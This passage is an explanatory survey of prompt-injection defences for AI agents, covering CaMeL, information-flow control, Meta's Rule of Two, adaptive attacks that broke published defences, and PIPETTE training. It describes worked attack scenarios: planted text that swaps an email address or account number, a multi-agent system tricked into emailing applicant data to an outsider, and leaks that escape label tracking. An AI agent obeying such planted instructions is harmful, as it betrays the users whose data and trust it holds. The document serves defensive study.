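A few defences come with an argument, based on their design, that a certain kind of attack can't work however the attacker words it. Most have only blocked the attacks that people have tried. A design argument is stronger evidence than a test, but so far such arguments cover disclosure and execution much better than false belief.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

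The best-known defence by design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It limits what a fooled model can do but doesn't make the model harder to fool. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans without reading untrusted text and a second reads that text but can't use tools.

Willison, who proposed this pattern, explains a weakness that CaMeL's designers found in it (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The second model has to read the notes to find the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

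CaMeL therefore controls the data as well as the plan:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fixes which tools can run and in what order.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it asks the second, *quarantined* model. The program can require the reply to be an email address, but not that the address be Bob's.
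3. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as a rule that email may go only to trusted addresses. If the call fails the check, the software can refuse it or ask the user.

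Computer scientists call this kind of tracking *information-flow control*. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give a simple version with two labels, U for untrusted and S for secret. When a program combines two values, the result takes the labels of both:

L(result) = L(x) ∪ L(y)

Text that combines a stranger's email with a salary review would have the label {U, S}, and a policy could prohibit sending it anywhere. FIDES, a similar system, also enforces confidentiality and integrity labels while the agent runs, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

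### A leak blocked and a false summary allowed

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise the morning's mail and to send the salary review to the address David gives in one of the messages. The program passes all the messages to the quarantined model. One message is from an outsider and contains text meant to make the model replace David's address with the outsider's and change a supplier's account number in the summary. Assume that the model outputs both the wrong address and the wrong account number. The firm's policy allows a document to be sent only to people listed as readers on its label, and the review's label lists Maria and David.

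| Step in the program | What happens | Policy check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find David's address | The model returns the outsider's address | May the program read Maria's mail? Yes | Allowed |
| Send the review to that address | The software prepares an email to the outsider | Is the recipient one of the review's readers? No | Blocked |
| Summarise the messages | The model writes the wrong account number | May the program read Maria's mail? Yes | Allowed |
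| Show the summary to Maria | The wrong number appears on her screen | May Maria read her own mail? Yes | Allowed |

The policy worked as written, because it controls who receives information, not whether it is accurate. A stricter policy could keep Maria from seeing anything derived from a stranger's email, but it would also block every accurate summary of those emails.

CaMeL's designers do not aim to prevent attacks that only turn one text into another, according to the blog post *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection*. Tallam and Miller (2025) also point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the system tracks what goes into tools but does not inspect the agent's final answer to the user.

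A program that had the quarantined model summarise each message in a separate conversation would limit the damage, because the outsider's email could then distort only its own summary. Garby and colleagues' programming language, LLMbda, has a command for this kind of isolation. They demonstrated it by extracting postcodes from three addresses, but did not test it on email summaries. Isolation would not suit requests that require comparing messages. The outsider could still pose as the supplier in their own email, but Maria would then have the sender's address to check.

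### What the protection costs

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. That figure depends heavily on the model and the policies. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks off and on. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Policy checks | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
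|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Most of the protection came from fixing the plan. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan would never have included. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed by about 30 percentage points.

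These results may make the policies look less worthwhile than they are, because the benchmark's attacks are a fixed set that nobody designed to beat CaMeL. A persistent attacker would aim at the gaps that the policies close. The size of the drop in task completion is also uncertain, because there were only 16 different tasks and the margin of error on each completion rate is more than 20 percentage points either way.

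*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the fixed plan alone, without policies, on professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner has to write its program before it sees any data, and stronger models seem better at this. If that trend continues, the loss will shrink, but the results do not show how much well-chosen policies would add to it.

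According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, existing information-flow methods also slow agents down enough to limit their use where people expect quick replies.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The protection holds only where the interpreter tracks the labels. Garby and colleagues found two ways for a secret to escape CaMeL's tracking. In one, a program changes a variable if a bank balance is low and leaves it alone if the balance is high. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens, so an unchanged variable can reveal that the balance is high while still counting as public.

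The other leak is in the ordinary code that restarts a program after an error. An attacker can learn one yes-or-no fact about a secret from whether a policy blocked an attempt, and could recover the whole secret by triggering enough attempts.

Teams of agents create a larger gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gave work to a database agent and a notification agent, with CaMeL protecting all three. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack.

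The coordinator's program pasted the database text into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had followed its own rules. The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of agents with a source of untrusted data has this flaw if the agents communicate in the ordinary way.

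Their remedy passes instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving planner never reads the data. On their benchmark, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the remedy. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly all of the 12.9%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may only mean the benchmark's attacks are weak. These percentages are therefore weaker evidence than the argument from CaMeL's design for how much protection it adds to a recent model.

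Garby and colleagues wrote proofs that a computer can check. Their main theorem concerns *noninterference*, which roughly means that if two runs differ only in data an observer is not allowed to learn about, the observer is as likely to see any given result in one run as in the other. The theorem does not cover what the observer could learn from whether the program finishes. The same mathematics also applies to stopping untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted data.

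They also built an agent, Randori, on this foundation. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies. This was partly due to *endorsement*, in which the plan specifies in advance that a particular piece of untrusted data will be treated as trusted. An auditor can see each of these exceptions in the code.

Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but could not do the task either. CaMeL failed in the same way in its own evaluation. When a user tells an agent to do whatever a document says, tracking the document's source can't distinguish a genuine instruction from a forged one.

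### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule adapts the lethal trifecta. It applies to execution as well as disclosure because C includes changing things.

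Developers can apply the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or run in a test environment with no private data, which removes B. It could also send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a task, for example by browsing the web first and then giving up external communication before it opens private files.

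Meta argues that this prevents an attacker from using hostile text to gain sensitive access and then cause a harmful action, but it reports no tests of the rule. In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) objects that the rule treats A and C together as safe, even though an agent with no private data can still do damage if a stranger's text can make it change things.

How serious this objection is depends on what counts as a sensitive system. Cline's bug-sorting agent had A, B and C in practice because its shell gave it a route to the publishing credentials, though it might have seemed to have only A and C. Developers can follow the rule only if they know everything their agent can reach.

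A belief attack needs only untrusted input (A) and someone who reads the answer. Meta acknowledges that following its Rule of Two is not enough to prevent "misinformation in the agent's response", which it lists among the less serious results of prompt injection. A wrong university in a biography fits that description, but a wrong account number on an invoice can be more serious because the reader may send money to it.

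### Defences that adaptive attacks broke

The other common defences try to make the model, or a separate detector, recognise planted instructions. Developers can mark untrusted text, repeat the user's request after it, train the model on examples of attacks, or add a detector. All of these rely on learned behaviour, so the evidence for them comes from tests.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs or adjusts to beat a particular defence. Automated attackers proposed a text, observed the result, revised the text and tried again. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. The table covers ten of the defences, because the other two concern users who try to get harmful content from a model.

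| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
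| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded at rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also compared people with an automated attacker on the same selection of scenarios. The automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them, while the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

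The tests favoured the automated attacker, which could see how confident each filter was and, by design, had no tight limit on computing power. An outsider who emails Maria once has neither advantage, so the table does not measure her risk. It does show that a vendor can't prove a defence secure by reporting that it stopped a list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection because they are easy to add and block some careless attackers.

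Most of these tests measured unwanted actions, but two measured changes to the model's answer. In the StruQ test, the attacker had to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of its real answer. In the Data Sentinel test, the attacker had to make the model do a different task, such as detecting spam instead of judging whether a message's tone was positive. The attackers succeeded against both defences, so there is no reason to expect this kind of protection to be stronger against false answers than against unwanted tool calls.

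### When more training attacks do not help

Nasr and colleagues suggest that training could work better if developers kept generating new attacks while training the model. In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested which attacks make good training material. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. They then trained each model on the successful attacks and tested it on 40 other tasks with three attack methods not used in its training. The table gives the highest success rate among those three methods.

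| Model and training method | Training attacks, RL-Hammer | Training attacks, PISmith | Hijacked after RL-Hammer | Hijacked after PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 15.0% | 20.0% |

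In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and gets a reward for good results. In imitation, it learns to copy what the original model did when there was no attack. PISmith found more attacks, but training on them produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), a Help Net Security report, describes the agents trained on the bigger collection as "easier to hijack". The comparison is with agents trained on the smaller collection, not with untrained agents. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against the untrained Qwen model.

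The evidence that a larger collection does harm is weak. For Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger, so those two rows provide little evidence about the effect of size. For Qwen, where the sizes differed substantially, one result favoured the larger collection and the other favoured the smaller. The large gap in the first row is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the gaps in the other rows are one or two tasks. The study does show that a developer can add thousands of successful attacks without getting a safer agent.

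He and colleagues think this happens because an attack tool that finds a working technique tends to reuse it with different wording, so the agent sees many versions of a few techniques. To test this, they had a language model judge how well the techniques in each collection explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.2 out of 1 for Qwen, and PISmith's stopped improving too.

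Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an additional reward for new techniques:

extra reward = success × (1 − explained)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and "explained" is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully known techniques account for the attack. A successful attack earns 0.1 if its explained score is 0.9, and 0.8 if that score is 0.2. After agents were trained on the resulting collection, persistent automated attackers succeeded against them on no more than 10% of the 40 tasks. That is promising, but the designers ran the test themselves, as the designers of the 12 broken defences had.

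Training can also make an agent less useful. Imitation training cut Llama's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 40% to about 16%, perhaps because the model learned to stop whenever it read text that looked like an instruction. PIPETTE avoided this drop for Qwen, which completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

He et al. reward an agent during reinforcement learning only if it completes the user's task and does not carry out the attacker's. Whether such a reward would discourage a false summary depends on how the developer checks that the user's task was completed. If the check accepts any summary of the right messages, an agent could earn the full reward for a summary that contains a wrong account number.

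### Measures against false belief

Defences against attacks on user belief mostly have to help the reader check an answer. Source links are the most familiar example, but the user experiments did not test them. There is less evidence for this kind of defence than for defences against unwanted tool calls.

Software could separate quoted text from text the model has written. For example, it could copy the account number directly from the supplier's message and display it beside the sender's address, with the model's summary in a separate box. A program could also check that any account number in the summary appears in the message the summary cites. This check would catch the altered number in Maria's summary without needing a record of the genuine account. It would not catch a missing fraud warning or a misleading paraphrase.

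An information-flow system already has much of the information this needs, because it labels each value by source. CaMeL uses the labels to decide which tool calls to allow, but an application could also show them to the reader. A summary of ten messages would inherit all ten sources, so the labels would be more informative if the application summarised each message separately.

Tallam and Miller propose a further check, in which a second model scans each answer for suspicious links, planted instructions and contradictions. They say that such models detect contradictions with over 90% accuracy, but that figure is for a standard set of sentence pairs, not text that an attacker wrote to pass the check. The results for other filters are also a reason for caution about this one.

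To counter planted memories, an assistant could show the user each new memory, name the page or email it came from and offer to delete it. A user who had asked only for a summary could then notice that the assistant had also saved a preference for a certain company. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks and defences for agents, lists significant limits of automatic defences for memory. A-MemGuard depends on memories agreeing with one another, so it might fail if an attacker planted several that agreed. SMSR was tested mostly on invented office scenarios.

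NeuroTaint, the system presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026), traces untrusted text even after a model has reworded it or stored it in memory for a later session. In tests on 400 scenarios, it detected the influence of such text substantially better than FIDES. It works after the event, so it would not have stopped the financial officer in Microsoft's example from reading a biased recommendation, but it might help an investigator connect the recommendation to the button that caused it.

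Limits on links have the clearest effect, though mainly on disclosure. Meta recommends that a travel assistant open only web addresses from trusted sources and never ones it has built itself, because those could carry private data. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes similar controls for Gemini, including cleaning up web addresses and restricting which tools can follow one another. Google can change these rules quickly, without retraining a model. The rules can also remove a link to a fake login page, but a false warning with a telephone number contains no link to remove.

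### Can prompt injection be solved?

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, and warns that language models may not suit systems whose owners can't tolerate the remaining risk. Gavish writes that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and Meta calls it an unsolved weakness in all language models. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

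Others are more hopeful about design. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence that does not simply add more AI, and argues that a filter which stops 99% of attacks fails as security because attackers will look for the other 1%. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere (discussed in Willison, 2025), proposes agents that can't carry out arbitrary tasks, which limits what an attacker can do with a planted instruction.

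The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both expect models to remain confusable and want ordinary software to limit the consequences. David C recommends safeguards outside the model and cites the CaMeL paper as an early example. The CaMeL paper says plainly that it has not solved prompt injection, because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who face too many approval requests may start to accept them all.

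Whether a contained agent can be useful enough remains in dispute. David C relays a simple rule that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an assistant that had read a stranger's email could not then search Maria's files or send mail for her, so it would lose much of its purpose. CaMeL is less restrictive because its planner never reads the email, and it loses less usefulness with stronger models, which supports the view that contained agents can be useful enough. But some requests, such as "do what this message asks", require the agent to take instructions from text that the design is meant to keep away from the planner.

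The case for containment is strong for disclosure and execution but much weaker for user belief. When an assistant tells Maria about a stranger's email, the stranger's words have to influence what she reads, and neither side has a design that guarantees they won't mislead her.
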